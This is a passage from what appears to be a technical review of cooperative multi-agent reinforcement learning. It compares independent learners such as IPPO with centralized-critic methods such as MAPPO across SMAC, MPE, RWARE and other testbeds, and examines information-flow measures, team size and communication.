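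In **Speaker-Listener**, directed action information was above 0.15, the highest of the three tasks, which makes sense because the speaker has to steer the listener through messages. Memory also helped a lot, probably because it makes the speaker's code easier to learn. Early in training the speaker sends symbols partly at random, and a listener that can combine several messages is less likely to be misled by one of them. The best teams without memory should still do about as well as the best teams with it, because the speaker can name the target at every step and the listener can act on the latest message alone.

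In **Reference**, the channel has ten symbols. Tessera and colleagues argue that agents have little reason to use their history because the information about targets is available at every step. History–action relevance was the lowest of the three, at about 0.06, and fell during training, but memory improved the return. An agent never sees its own target and has to learn it from its partner's messages, so here too memory may have helped by letting agents combine several messages.

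**Spread** counts as fully observable, but memory can help there in at least two ways. It lets an agent recover teammates' velocities, which the observations omit. It can also help an agent stick to one landmark. When two agents are about equally far from two landmarks, a feed-forward agent may switch targets as the distances shift slightly from step to step, while a recurrent agent can keep to its first choice.

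Neither reason involves private information, yet private information flow was higher in Spread than in the other two tasks. Tessera and colleagues interpret this as agents relying on each other's private trajectories to avoid choosing the same landmark. But in the standard version of Spread, every agent can see those trajectories. Private information flow was lower in Speaker-Listener, where only the speaker knows the target.

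The researchers checked one of the measures, observation–action relevance, against behaviour. For feed-forward IPPO, it was much higher in Spread than in Reference, which suggests that agents in Spread rely more on what they currently see. When the researchers added random noise to the observations, up to half of each feature's normal variation, returns fell further in Spread. This supports the measure, but only in two tasks.

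### What private information flow can detect

Private information flow is the result most relevant to Argument A, because Tessera and colleagues relate it to meaningful partial observability. It exceeded its baseline in two-thirds of the SMAC-style maps and two-thirds of the SMACv2-style maps. They infer that teammates' information already mattered in several of the older maps, and that the redesign may not have increased its importance as the designers intended. There were only three SMACv2-style maps, so a different result on one would have changed the SMACv2-style share by 33 percentage points.

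The measure also has a problem that more maps would not solve, which follows from its definition:

1. During execution, agent j chooses its action using only its own history and current observation, plus a random draw if its policy is random.
2. Private information flow asks what a teammate's experience adds for someone who already knows j's history and current observation.
3. For that person, the only remaining uncertainty is j's random draw, and nothing that a teammate has seen can help predict it.

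The exact value is therefore zero for every team of separate agents in every scenario, as long as the agents make their random draws independently. In the ring of private bits, for example, private information matters about as much as it can, but each agent's guess is fully determined by its own bit, so private information flow is zero.

The positive values in the audit must then come from the estimation. The estimator does not have agent j's full history, only a three-step window or the internal state of its network, and it compares each moment with others that are only similar. Two Marines standing side by side see nearly the same enemies, so one Marine's observations can supply details that the estimator loses from the other's. This would raise the estimate even if neither Marine knew anything the other did not.

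History–action relevance provides a check on this explanation. A feed-forward policy receives no history as input, so its exact value is zero, but the audit's estimates are well above that. In the fully observable version of Overcooked, the estimates for feed-forward teams range from 0.10 to 0.17 and are higher than those for recurrent teams in four of the five layouts. For the MaBrax ant robot, the estimate is 0.46 for feed-forward IPPO and 0.02 for recurrent IPPO.

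Shuffling the actions does not remove this error, because it breaks the link between an agent's actions and its current observation as well as the link with its history. A feed-forward policy that responds strongly to its current observation can therefore score above the shuffled baseline on history–action relevance, since the last three observations resemble the current one. A better baseline would shuffle actions only among moments with nearly identical current observations.

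Tessera and colleagues have one piece of evidence that their measure of private information flow reflects something real. The designers of the second version of Overcooked deliberately hid information between teammates, and the share of layouts with private information flow rose from one in five to nine in eleven. This is a large increase, in the expected direction. But hiding part of the kitchen also means each agent's recent observations record the situation less completely, which could raise the estimate through the same blurring.

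Directed action information has a sounder basis, because it leaves out agent j's current observation. If a teammate has just moved into an aisle, agent j may see it there and turn away, so the teammate's past helps predict j's action. But this also happens when all agents see everything, and PyPI describes all five measures as predictive, not causal. Action–action coupling can be real in recurrent teams, because their members may remember a shared past, but the values are small. All five layouts in the first version of Overcooked met the criterion with values of 0.01 to 0.02, so one agent's action removed 1 to 2% of the remaining uncertainty about the other's.

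The audit did not retrain agents with their teammates' observations, which would have been a more direct test. Its measures describe only the policies that IPPO and MAPPO learned, and Tessera and colleagues caution that a stronger or weaker algorithm could give the same scenario a different profile. Agents that never learn to act on a teammate's signals would score low on directed action information even in a task where using those signals would greatly increase the return.

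## Does training with shared information help? Independent learners against centralized critics

Argument A assumes that decentralized methods tie with their rivals. For example, IPPO and MAPPO tie on both SMAC and MPE, although MAPPO's critic sees the global state and IPPO's does not. Agents act on local observations under both methods, so the comparison measures the benefit of centralized training, not the loss from decentralized execution. The gap between the two methods depends on the scenario and on how researchers implement and train them.

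### Why independent learning should have failed

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues give two reasons to expect independent learners to perform worse. First, their environment changes, as it does for IQL, which removes the usual guarantees of convergence. Second, an agent cannot always tell whether a bad result came from chance or from a teammate's exploration. For example, a warehouse robot that meets an exploring teammate in an aisle may learn to avoid the aisle, even if the teammate would never go there once trained.

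IPPO beat QMIX on three of SMAC's hardest maps, 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor and 6h_vs_8z, with only light tuning. It also beat the MAPPO results from a benchmarking paper of the time, by 80% to 0% on corridor and 60% to 9% on 6h_vs_8z. In the IPPO paper, replacing the local critic with one that received the full state made IPPO substantially worse on several hard maps.

They credit PPO's clipping, which may limit how quickly each agent's surroundings change. Without clipping, IPPO did poorly on all six maps they tried. Lowering the learning rate, which also slows changes to the policy, did not bring the unclipped version up to the performance of the clipped one.

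SMAC's maps may also have helped IPPO, which failed in a version of Stag Hunt, a game that penalizes an agent for hunting without its partner. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that SMAC avoids this problem because agents in a battle can replace one difficult simultaneous choice with a series of easier ones. For example, one Marine can start shooting at an enemy, and the others can see this and join in.

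### What the critic receives

Yu and colleagues got much better results from MAPPO: a median win rate of 100% on corridor and 88% on 6h_vs_8z. They found that the form of the critic's input mattered a great deal, and compared four centralized versions on SMAC:

- **All agents' observations joined together.** This input grows with the team and omits anything that no agent sees. It worked badly, especially on maps with many agents.
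- **SMAC's own global state.** This omits the agent's identity, its available actions and its distances to other units. It did better, but fell short on the harder maps.
- **The global state plus the agent's own observation.** This performed strongly.
- **The same combination with duplicate features removed.** This also performed strongly, and did better still on several maps.

With the last input, MAPPO's final win rate was within four percentage points of IPPO's on 22 of 23 maps. On 17 of these, both methods won more than 95% of their battles, which left little room for a difference. On the other five, the gaps were 1.6 to 3.9 points, small compared with the variation between training runs. On 6h_vs_8z, for example, IPPO's standard deviation across six seeds was 33 points.

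The exception was 27m_vs_30m, where MAPPO won 93.8% of battles and IPPO won 69.5%. Open-loop agents also win often on that map, so the global state probably helped by making the critic easier to train rather than by making up for information the agents lacked in battle.

Other choices mattered as much as centralization. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z, MAPPO's win rate was 84.4% without the duplicate features and 63.3% with them, while IPPO's was 82.8%, though results on this map varied widely between seeds. MAPPO learned poor policies on MMM2 and corridor when it trained on each batch of experience 15 times instead of 5 or 10. When each batch was split into four parts, it solved none of the maps tested.

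Centralized training did help in Hanabi, where MAPPO's critic also receives the cards hidden from the player. With two players, IPPO averaged 24.00 points out of 25 and MAPPO 23.89, but with five players, IPPO averaged 20.75 and MAPPO 23.04. In the football scenarios that Yu and colleagues tested, each agent observes the full state, so they treated the two methods as one.

### Nine algorithms on 25 tasks

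Papoudakis and colleagues ran the broadest of the early comparisons, in 2020 and 2021. They tested three independent learners (IQL, IPPO and IA2C), four methods with centralized critics (MAPPO, MAA2C, MADDPG and COMA), and VDN and QMIX. IA2C and MAA2C are simpler versions of IPPO and MAPPO that use each batch only once, without clipping. The 25 tasks were six matrix games, four MPE scenarios, five SMAC maps, three RWARE warehouses and seven versions of Level-Based Foraging, a grid game in which agents collect food that may take several of them to lift.

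For each method, they found the point in training where the average return over five seeds was highest and reported that average. These are the MPE and SMAC returns with parameter sharing for the two pairs that differ mainly in the critic's input:

| Scenario | IPPO | MAPPO | IA2C | MAA2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE Speaker-Listener | −13.1 | −10.7 | −12.6 | −10.7 |
| MPE Spread | −133.9 | −133.5 | −134.4 | −129.9 |
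| MPE Adversary | 12.2 | 11.3 | 12.1 | 12.1 |
| MPE Predator-Prey | 19.4 | 18.5 | 17.4 | 20.0 |
| SMAC 2s_vs_1sc | 20.2 | 20.2 | 20.2 | 20.2 |
| SMAC 3s5z | 13.4 | 20.4 | 18.6 | 20.0 |
| SMAC corridor | 18.0 | 17.1 | 18.6 | 9.0 |
| SMAC MMM2 | 11.4 | 17.8 | 10.7 | 10.4 |
| SMAC 3s_vs_5z | 19.4 | 18.2 | 4.4 | 6.7 |

IPPO and MAPPO tie on Spread, where each agent sees all the positions, so a centralized critic adds almost no information. They also tie on 2s_vs_1sc, where two Stalkers fight a single enemy that cannot move. Both Stalkers can usually see the enemy and each other, and both methods won every battle on this map in Yu and colleagues' experiments, so the map cannot be used to distinguish them.

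The methods differ on Speaker-Listener, where the listener does not know which landmark is the target but MAPPO's critic does. MAPPO's return varied much less between seeds (±0.3) than IPPO's (±3.5). Papoudakis and colleagues describe a poor solution to this task with a return of about −17. If three IPPO runs had matched MAPPO and two had got stuck at that solution, the average would be −13.2, almost exactly IPPO's score. The centralized critic therefore probably made training more reliable, rather than leading to a better communication code.

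On MMM2, ten units of three types fight twelve enemies, and each agent may see only part of the battle. Papoudakis and colleagues found that MAPPO scored 6.4 more than IPPO, which fits their conclusion that agents need centralized information in training when they must coordinate closely under partial observability. But MAA2C, which got the same extra information, scored no better than IA2C. Yu and colleagues found a much smaller gap between MAPPO and IPPO on this map, with win rates of 90.6% and 86.7%, after at most a quarter as many training steps. Much of the gap in the earlier study therefore probably arose because IPPO was not trained well.

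The same is probably true on 3s5z, where MAPPO led by 7 points. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, IPPO and MAPPO both won 96.9% of games on that map, and open-loop agents do as well on it as agents with full observations. On corridor, the centralized critic cut A2C's return from 18.6 to 9.0 but made little difference to PPO's.

The value-based methods show no consistent benefit from training with shared information either. On MMM2, QMIX scored 18.4 and IQL 13.7, but on 3s_vs_5z IQL scored 21.2, the best of all nine methods, while QMIX scored 16.0.

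### Why theory predicts a tie

The two kinds of critic should often tie even when hidden information matters. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compare a critic that receives one agent's history with a critic that receives every agent's history. If both critics are accurate, the expected update to the agent's policy is the same. Write h_i and a_i for the agent's own history and action, and h and a for those of the whole team. Then

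Q_i(h_i, a_i) = E[ Q(h, a) | h_i, a_i ]

The argument has three steps:

1. The local critic's value is the average of the centralized critic's values over everything that the teammates might have seen and done, given what this agent has seen and done.
2. The centralized critic gives a separate value for each of those cases. The agent cannot tell them apart when it acts, so its policy has to treat them alike, and the updates average the values over many episodes.
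3. Both routes lead to the same average, so both critics push the policy in the same direction.

Lyu and colleagues illustrate this with a version of the Climb Game. Suppose both agents choose among three actions at random. Depending on the teammate's choice, agent 1's first action yields a reward of 11, −30 or 0 (average −6.3), its second yields −30, 7 or 0 (average −7.7), and its third yields 0, 6 or 5 (average 3.7). A centralized critic learns that one pair of actions is worth 11, but the update for the first action still averages that reward with the −30 and the 0. Independent and centralized critics therefore both steer agents towards the third action. In 50 training runs per method, teams with either kind of critic settled on a pair worth 5, while a central controller always found the pair worth 11.

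In Papoudakis and colleagues' version of this game, IPPO, MAPPO, IA2C and MAA2C all earned exactly 175, which is 100 below the maximum. Because all four fell short, their tie is not evidence that agents coordinate well without central control.

The centralized critic also makes individual updates noisier. In a game where two agents make breakfast, cereal with milk is worth 3, pickles with vodka is worth 1 and any other combination is worth 0. If the teammate picks milk half the time, an accurate local critic always values cereal at 1.5. A centralized critic values it at 3 or 0, depending on what the teammate picked. The average is the same, but an agent learning from a few examples gets a less steady signal.

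These results assume accurate critics, but in practice critics must be trained. A local critic is harder to train because it must average over teammates whose behaviour keeps changing, whereas a centralized critic can tell their different behaviours apart. Lyu and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off between errors in the critic and noise in the policy updates, so either method can perform better in practice. In most of their tasks, the two kinds of history-based critic performed identically. In Capture Target, where agents must catch a moving target at the same time, the centralized version fell further behind as the grid grew from 6 × 6 to 12 × 12.

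### Critics that see only the state

The equivalence does not hold for a critic that receives the global state without the agents' histories. Such a critic can push the policy in the wrong direction, as the decentralized tiger problem shows. Listening doesn't move the tiger, so the state stays the same and the critic values each action the same whether or not the agents have listened. Under the policy that Lyu and colleagues analyse, it values another round of listening at about −18 wherever the tiger is, even when both agents have heard the tiger on the left twice and are about to open the right-hand door, which is safe with a probability of 99.9% and earns a reward of 20. The critic therefore gives the agents no incentive to gather information.

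Adding the histories to the state removes this bias but makes the updates noisier. Lyu and colleagues place MAPPO in this category because its critic can use both histories and state. The reduced bias may partly explain why Yu and colleagues got better results when they added each agent's observation to the global state, although they attribute the improvement to local features that the global state lacked, such as the available actions.

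The weakness of state-only critics rarely shows up in SMAC and MPE. *A Deeper Understanding of State-Based Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2022) found that they performed best in most of the SMAC scenarios it tested. The paper's explanation is that distant units seldom affect what an agent should do, so the state and the agent's history imply similar values. In many MPE scenarios, agents see everything. A method with a state-only critic can therefore do well on both testbeds and still fail on a task where agents have to gather information.

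### A tie in training and a loss in execution

IPPO and MAPPO can tie even when agents would benefit from their teammates' information. Lyu and colleagues' Guess Game is in effect the two-agent ring of private bits, with the fractional reward rescaled to run from −10 to 10. Every pair of separate policies averages 0, so local and centralized critics must tie, but a central controller would earn 10 every time.

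A centralized critic can help the agents agree on a good set of rules, such as what the messages mean in Speaker-Listener, but it cannot give an agent access to what its teammate has just seen.

IPPO and MAPPO score nearly the same on SMACv2. Ellis and colleagues infer that MAPPO gains little from the global state there, which is a fair conclusion about training. But the tie does not show that SMACv2 lacks useful private information, because the two methods would also tie on a task with a lot of it if both critics were accurate.

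### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments have not settled whether IPPO or MAPPO is better. *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025) tested both on SMACv2 with sparse rewards, using teams of five and ten. MAPPO learned to win battles and had the best average result of any method with five agents, but IPPO did much worse. A figure caption describes IPPO's win rate as "effectively zero", although the discussion calls its success rate non-trivial. The tie that Ellis and colleagues found may therefore depend on the reward for damage. When rewards are rare, a local critic has little to learn from, and access to the global state may help more.

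IPPO, however, beats MAPPO in the crossfire, vsrangers and ambush scenarios of *TABX* (2026), a fast battle simulator, though both are strong in most of its scenarios. The paper suggests that the benefit of a centralized critic depends on what agents can see and what state information is available in training. Noise from the centralized critic is another possible cause, and giving MAPPO's critic different inputs on the same maps would help to distinguish the two explanations.

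Outside these testbeds, *A Gamified Framework for Conflict-Driven Design* (2026) reports that MAPPO learned faster than independent learners in a board game and kept a higher return. The game mixes cooperation with competition, so this result is weak evidence about teams that share one reward.

### How independent are independent learners?

In most of the IPPO teams in these comparisons, the agents share one network, so a Marine that has never been surrounded can learn from the experience of one that has. The critic still receives only one agent's observation at a time, so sharing the network doesn't give an agent access to what its teammates currently see.

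Papoudakis and colleagues found that sharing parameters among agents raised average returns on every testbed except the matrix games. The averages were not clearly different, but the gains were visible in Speaker-Listener, Predator-Prey and the harder SMAC maps, and were larger where rewards were sparser. Parameter sharing is a form of centralized training that both IPPO and MAPPO use, so it may explain some of IPPO's success against MAPPO.

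Papers also use the name "IPPO" for different methods. Bhustali and colleagues treat the version with shared networks as a separate method, IPPO-PS. *Learning to Lead Themselves* (2025), which trains agents on Spread, gives each agent's critic the global state, so its "IPPO" is a version of MAPPO without parameter sharing.

| Source | What the critic of "IPPO" receives | Shared network? |
|---|---|---|
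| Schroeder de Witt and colleagues | The agent's own observations | Yes |
| Yu and colleagues | The agent's own observations | Yes, except in Speaker-Listener |
| Papoudakis and colleagues | The agent's own history | Tested both ways |
| Bhustali and colleagues | The agent's own observations | No; IPPO-PS shares |
| *Learning to Lead Themselves* | The global state | No |

Separating the effects of the two kinds of sharing would require four versions of the same algorithm, one for each combination of local or centralized critics with shared or separate networks. Comparing only IPPO and MAPPO with shared networks covers two of the four, and neither is fully independent.

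## Team size: what two, four or twenty-seven agents can show

Argument A also assumes that the testbeds' teams are about as large as the teams its conclusion covers. SMAC has no scenario with more than 27 agents, and most published MPE and RWARE results come from teams of two to four. Whether those results apply to larger teams depends on what gets harder as a team grows, and whether it gets harder only for separate agents or also for a central controller.

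### What grows with the team

If every agent has five actions, a team of four has 5^4 = 625 joint actions and a team of ten has 5^10 = 9,765,625. An agent that chooses its own action still has only five options, so this growth mainly hurts a central controller that estimates a value for every joint action. Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026), in *Coordination Matters*, trained such a controller on a problem where agents choose which tasks to carry out. With 15 actions per agent, it was practical for three agents (3,375 joint actions) but not for five (759,375). A second central controller, which does not list the joint actions separately, remained practical in every setting, including the largest team, which had nine agents.

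Joint actions also make exploration harder. Level-Based Foraging has a version in which all agents must try to lift the same food at the same step. If agents next to the food pick at random among their six actions, two agents both try to lift it with probability 1/36, three with 1/216 and four with 1/1,296. Papoudakis and colleagues found that six of their nine methods earned the full return with two agents, but none learned the version with three or more. A central controller exploring at random would face the same odds, so decentralization does not explain the failure.

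Credit is also harder to assign in a larger team. Suppose the deliveries of each warehouse robot in a team of n vary independently, with the same standard deviation. Under a shared reward, the standard deviation of the teammates' combined deliveries is √(n − 1) times that of the robot's own, which is 1 times for two robots, 1.7 for four and 5.1 for 27. A critic that sees the whole warehouse can predict some of the teammates' deliveries and account for them, while a critic limited to a three-by-three view mostly cannot.

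The noise that a centralized critic adds to policy updates can also grow with the team. *Oryx* (Formanek, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2025) cites a bound from earlier work on the variance of this noise. The bound is proportional to n − 1, so it is 26 times as high for 27 agents as for two, although the actual noise may be far below it. Comparing each action with the agent's own alternatives, while holding the other agents' actions fixed, removes this factor. Both effects can grow with the team, so the theory doesn't settle which critic is better for larger teams.

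In the ring of private bits, the loss from decentralized execution grows with team size if the team is rewarded only when every agent is right. If the reward is instead the fraction of agents who are right, the loss stays at half the maximum score however large the team is.

### Two robots and four

Robots can also get in each other's way. Papoudakis and colleagues trained RWARE teams of two and four for 40 million steps, with five seeds per method. Their runs cover all four combinations of a local or centralized critic with separate or shared networks. The table gives deliveries per episode with 95% confidence intervals.

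| Warehouse | IPPO, separate networks | MAPPO, separate networks | IPPO, shared network | MAPPO, shared network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny, 2 robots | 8.7 ± 4.0 | 17.5 ± 4.5 | 20.2 ± 1.8 | 21.2 ± 1.5 |
| Tiny, 4 robots | 14.1 ± 5.2 | 38.7 ± 3.0 | 31.8 ± 10.7 | 49.4 ± 1.2 |
| Small, 4 robots | 5.8 ± 0.4 | 13.8 ± 1.6 | 19.8 ± 3.1 | 27.0 ± 1.8 |

With a shared network, MAPPO beat IPPO by 5% with two robots in the tiny warehouse, by 55% with four robots there, and by 37% with four in the small warehouse. The confidence intervals overlap for two robots but not for four. In the tiny warehouse with four robots, IPPO's interval runs from 21.1 to 42.5 and MAPPO's from 48.2 to 50.6.

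Papoudakis and colleagues explain this pattern by blocked aisles, which are a much bigger problem for four robots than for two, so only the larger team gains much from information about robots outside an agent's view. Their evidence comes from IA2C and MAA2C. With a shared network, two robots made 8.2 deliveries under IA2C and 8.4 under MAA2C. Four robots made 26.3 and 32.5 in the tiny warehouse, where the intervals overlap, and 6.5 and 10.3 in the small one, where they do not.

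The results with separate networks are harder to explain this way. With two robots, MAPPO made twice as many deliveries as IPPO, even though two robots rarely block each other. The centralized critic must therefore also help in some other way, perhaps by discounting the teammate's deliveries. The shared-network teams tied only on their best scores. Averaged over training, MAPPO made 15.4 deliveries with two robots and IPPO made 12.6, so MAPPO learned faster.

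Sharing a network mattered as much as the choice of critic. It more than doubled IPPO's deliveries in all three warehouses, and IPPO with a shared network beat MAPPO with separate ones in two of the three. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that separate networks let agents specialize, but they usually need more training, and the computation required grows in proportion to the size of the team. The warehouse robots are identical, so they have little to gain from specializing.

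Going from two robots to four on the same floor area also makes the warehouse twice as crowded. With one request per robot, the number of requested shelves doubles too, so a robot is more likely to come across one.

Deliveries per robot suggest that the extra requests matter. With a shared network, they fell from 10.1 to 8.0 for IPPO when the team grew from two robots to four, but rose from 10.6 to 12.4 for MAPPO. Crowding cannot explain MAPPO's rise. A shared network learns from twice as much experience per step with four robots, but MAPPO's deliveries per robot also rose with separate networks, from 8.7 to 9.7. The most likely reason for the rise is that requested shelves were easier to find.

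The small warehouse has nearly twice the floor area of the tiny one, so four robots there are about as crowded as two in the tiny warehouse. MAPPO's lead was 37% with four robots in the small warehouse but 5% with two in the tiny one. Crowding therefore does not explain the whole gap, though the small warehouse also has longer trips and rarer rewards.

RWARE's hard setting offers a cleaner comparison because it halves the number of requests. Four robots would then look for two shelves, as two robots do on the standard setting. If MAPPO's lead were still much larger with four robots, the extra requests could not be the cause.

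### Counting blocked moves

Papoudakis and colleagues did not report how often robots blocked each other. Cardei and colleagues measured this for IPPO and MAPPO in the same three warehouse settings by logging every attempt to move forward that left the robot in place.

| Warehouse | IPPO, deliveries | MAPPO, deliveries | IPPO, blocked moves | MAPPO, blocked moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny, 2 robots | 2.7 ± 1.7 | 3.4 ± 5.1 | 1.4% | 1.0% |
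| Tiny, 4 robots | 18.5 ± 12.7 | 4.7 ± 6.2 | 2.9% | 2.1% |
| Small, 4 robots | 2.7 ± 1.9 | 0.1 ± 0.3 | 2.3% | 0.2% |

In the tiny warehouse, doubling the number of robots roughly doubled the share of blocked moves for both methods. This fits the idea that larger teams obstruct each other more, but at most about 3% of moves were blocked. The teams had also learned badly, so these measurements are weak evidence about how often robots in competent teams block each other.

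Training settings probably explain much of the difference in deliveries. With four robots in the tiny warehouse, MAPPO made 4.7 deliveries in Cardei and colleagues' study and 49.4 in Papoudakis and colleagues' earlier one, both after 40 million steps. Cardei and colleagues used the standard settings of the earlier study's software library without tuning them for each environment, while Papoudakis and colleagues had tuned theirs on exactly this task. IPPO also beat MAPPO with four robots in the later study, reversing the earlier ranking, although the intervals in the tiny warehouse overlap. Changing the settings can therefore matter more than going from two robots to four.

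A low rate of blocked moves can also mean that a team is hardly working. In the small warehouse, MAPPO's robots were almost never blocked, but they stood idle for 19% of their actions and made about one delivery every eight episodes. Cardei and colleagues report steps per delivery too, but their software records a zero for episodes without deliveries. MAPPO's 42 steps look much better than IPPO's 132 on that measure, which Cardei and colleagues warn has to be read together with the number of deliveries.

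### Changing one thing at a time

Cardei and colleagues built the Spatial Task Allocation Testbed (STAT) to separate team size from crowding and workload. Agents choose tasks on a grid, travel to them and carry them out. If several agents choose the same task at once, the nearest one gets it and the others lose a step. Agents cannot collide, and each one sees the whole state. The researchers trained nine methods with five seeds in nine settings, which let them change the grid area, the number of tasks or the number of agents while keeping the other two fixed.

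The table shows MAPPO's results for one change of each kind. A conflict is a task that more than one agent has chosen at the same moment.

| What changed | What stayed fixed | Return | Tasks completed per step | Conflicts per decision point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid from 25 × 15 to 50 × 30 | 5 agents, 25 tasks | 1,291 → 846 | 0.33 → 0.17 | 0.13 → 0.09 |
| Tasks from 25 to 50 | 5 agents, 50 × 30 grid | 846 → 2,701 | 0.17 → 0.19 | 0.09 → 0.05 |
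| Agents from 5 to 9 | 25 tasks, 50 × 30 grid | 846 → 908 | 0.17 → 0.27 | 0.09 → 0.18 |

The larger grid slowed the team down because agents had further to travel. Adding agents, unlike enlarging the grid, made them choose the same tasks more often. With 80% more agents, the team completed tasks about 52% faster and had twice as many conflicts. RWARE's standard settings change crowding and workload along with team size, so these effects cannot be separated using a single score.

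Comparing returns across team sizes can also be misleading. In STAT, with 12 tasks on a 10 × 6 grid, going from three agents to five raised MAPPO's completion rate from 0.41 to 0.56 tasks per step, but its return fell from 513 to 507. Each agent incurs a penalty of 1 for every step on which it does not complete a task. Five agents finished in about 22 steps, compared with 29 for three agents, but they incurred more penalties because they used about 108 agent-steps instead of 88.

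#### Equal returns, different coordination

Cardei and colleagues also compared every pair of methods within each setting, for a total of 276 pairs. In 121 pairs, the average returns were within 1% of each other. In 38 of those, one team lost at least twice as many agent turns to conflicts as the other, and in nine pairs either the lost turns or the number of conflicts differed at least fivefold.

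With five agents and 100 tasks, for example, independent Q-learning scored 6,106 and MAA2C 6,090. The Q-learning team lost 0.154 agent turns per decision point to conflicts, and the MAA2C team lost 0.017. But the Q-learning team completed tasks slightly faster, so its extra conflicts did it little harm. An agent loses one step to a conflict in STAT, while travelling to a task on the large grid can take many. Similar mistakes could do much more harm in a warehouse, where two robots that choose the same aisle may block it.

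An experiment that penalized conflicts supports this reading. The penalty reduced the rate of conflicts by 22% for the central controller that scales to larger teams, 12% for QMIX and 4% for independent Q-learning, while the return from the tasks themselves changed by less than 0.4% for all three. Equal returns therefore show that the teams did equally well under STAT's rules, but they are poor evidence that the teams would still tie if conflicts lowered returns more.

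STAT provides no evidence about the loss from decentralized execution at any team size, because its agents see everything and so lose nothing by acting separately. IPPO and MAPPO have the same average return to two decimal places in seven of the nine settings, probably because both critics see the whole state. With nine agents, the central controller scored 910, close to MAPPO's 908 and below MAA2C's 929.

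Going from five agents to nine raised the central controller's training time by 36%, from 11.8 to 16.0 hours, and MAPPO's by 5%, from 8.3 to 8.7 hours. The two methods run on different software, so their total times are not directly comparable, but the increases suggest that this controller's training time depends more on team size than MAPPO's does.

#### Two foragers and three

Cardei and colleagues also ran Level-Based Foraging, where agents can have a limited view. With two agents and a limited view, IPPO and MAPPO both scored 0.98. With three agents, MAPPO scored 0.87 and IPPO 0.79 with a limited view, but the two methods were nearly equal with a full view, at 0.98 and 0.99.

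This resembles the warehouse pattern, in which a centralized critic helps once the team grows and agents cannot see everything. But the intervals for the limited view overlap, and the three-agent task also has a larger grid and different rules about who must help lift the food. Papoudakis and colleagues tested three agents with a limited view, with the same grid size and amount of food, and found little difference between IPPO (0.70) and MAPPO (0.72).

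### From five StarCraft units to twenty-seven

In SMACv2's symmetric battles, Ellis and colleagues found similar win rates with 5, 10 and 20 units a side, so they saw no clear rise in difficulty with team size. The enemy army grows with the team, and a unit in a large battle still fights only the few enemies within its range. With 20 units a side, most of the other 19 agents' observations may have little bearing on what a unit should do next.

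Formanek and colleagues make a similar point about the original SMAC, where many scenarios tend to get easier as the number of agents increases, as in the series 5m_vs_6m, 8m_vs_9m and 10m_vs_11m. The enemy's advantage in numbers also shrinks along this series, from 20% to 12.5% to 10%, which could make the larger battles easier even if team size itself had no effect. In SMACv2, the enemy's advantage is larger at 20 against 23 (15%) than at 10 against 11 (10%), which may have contributed to the especially low win rates in the larger battle.

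MAPPO clearly outperforms IPPO on 27m_vs_30m, SMAC's largest scenario, possibly because it assigns credit better among the 27 agents, but one map is not enough to establish a trend.

### Fifty agents, and more than a thousand

Newer central controllers avoid listing joint actions by choosing one agent's action at a time, so ten agents with five actions each need 50 outputs instead of nearly ten million. Their main computational bottleneck has been relating the agents to each other. The Multi-Agent Transformer does this with attention, which compares every agent with all agents, including itself. That takes 100 comparisons for ten agents and 262,144 for 512.

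Daniel and colleagues replaced attention with a component whose computing needs grow in proportion to the number of agents, and matched the transformer's performance. Mahjoub, Abramowitz and colleagues (2024) tested another central controller in *Sable*. It scored best on 34 of 45 tasks, against three for the Multi-Agent Transformer, and ran up to 6.5 times as many steps per second when they scaled the team to 512 agents. They also report running it with more than a thousand agents, with memory use growing linearly. If memory use is exactly proportional to team size, 1,000 agents need 100 times as much as ten, whereas storing every pairwise comparison would take 10,000 times as much.

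Like Xu and colleagues' controller, these methods address the computational objection to central control but not the communication objection, and the controller has to receive more data as the team grows.

The closest comparison between central control and separate agents in large teams comes from Formanek and colleagues, who tested teams of up to 50 agents. In their task, Connector, each agent has to reach its own target on a grid and leaves a trail that no agent can cross. One agent's route can therefore block another's, and coordination matters more as the grid fills up.

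The researchers trained two methods on recorded experience, with no practice in the simulator. Oryx is a central controller in which each agent's choice can depend on the choices already made by others. Like QMIX, MAICQ learns with shared information but has separate policies. For each team size, they recorded 20 million steps of Sable's training and randomly selected 1 million of them as the data for both methods. They scored results on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is Sable's performance at the end of training.

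Oryx and MAICQ performed similarly in small teams. From about 23 agents, Oryx came close to Sable's performance, while MAICQ reached only about 25% of it. MAICQ improved temporarily between 23 and 30 agents. Formanek and colleagues attribute this to the slightly larger grid they had to introduce at that point, which made the task less crowded. From 30 to 50 agents, the grid stayed the same size and Oryx kept its lead.

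A gap this large does not appear in tests with a handful of agents, so it is good evidence that small teams can be a poor guide to large ones. The gap is weaker evidence about the performance lost to decentralized execution, because the methods also differ in their memory and in how they learn from data. The data also came from a central controller. Some of its recorded moves may have depended on observations that a separate agent does not have, so that agent cannot learn when to copy them.

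A smaller experiment in the same paper suggests that learning accounts for at least part of the gap. Two agents in a maze must first choose different colours, then remember their choice and reach the matching targets without obstructing each other. Oryx succeeded in 94 to 99% of episodes. MAICQ never succeeded when trained on the expert recordings, even though the agents could solve the colour problem without communicating if one always chose green and the other orange.

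Training both methods on their own experience in the simulator would remove the advantage that the recordings may give a central controller. Keeping the number of agents per cell constant as the team grows would separate the effect of team size from the effect of crowding.

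## Communication and central control: what the testbeds leave free of charge

While they act, the members of a team can exchange nothing, a limited number of messages, or everything they observe, as central control requires. Agents trained with IPPO, MAPPO or QMIX exchange nothing. Other experiments on SMAC, MPE and RWARE test what messages and central control add. These experiments are relevant to Argument B, the inference that central control is better in practice because it wins on the testbeds.

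### Silent agents that infer what teammates see

Agents that cannot send messages may still know a good deal about each other. In SMAC, they observe the allies in range, and units that stand close together see mostly the same enemies. Two Marines, each with a sight range of nine, see 79% of the same area when they are three apart and 39% when they are nine apart. A message from a nearby teammate would therefore repeat much of what the agent already knows.

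Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Think How Your Teammates Think*, built a method called AIM on this overlap. At each step, an AIM agent does the following:

1. It picks out the part of its own observation that a teammate can also see, and recalculates the positions relative to that teammate.
2. It combines this reconstructed view with a summary of its own history to predict the teammate's action. During training, the algorithm compares the prediction with what the teammate really did.
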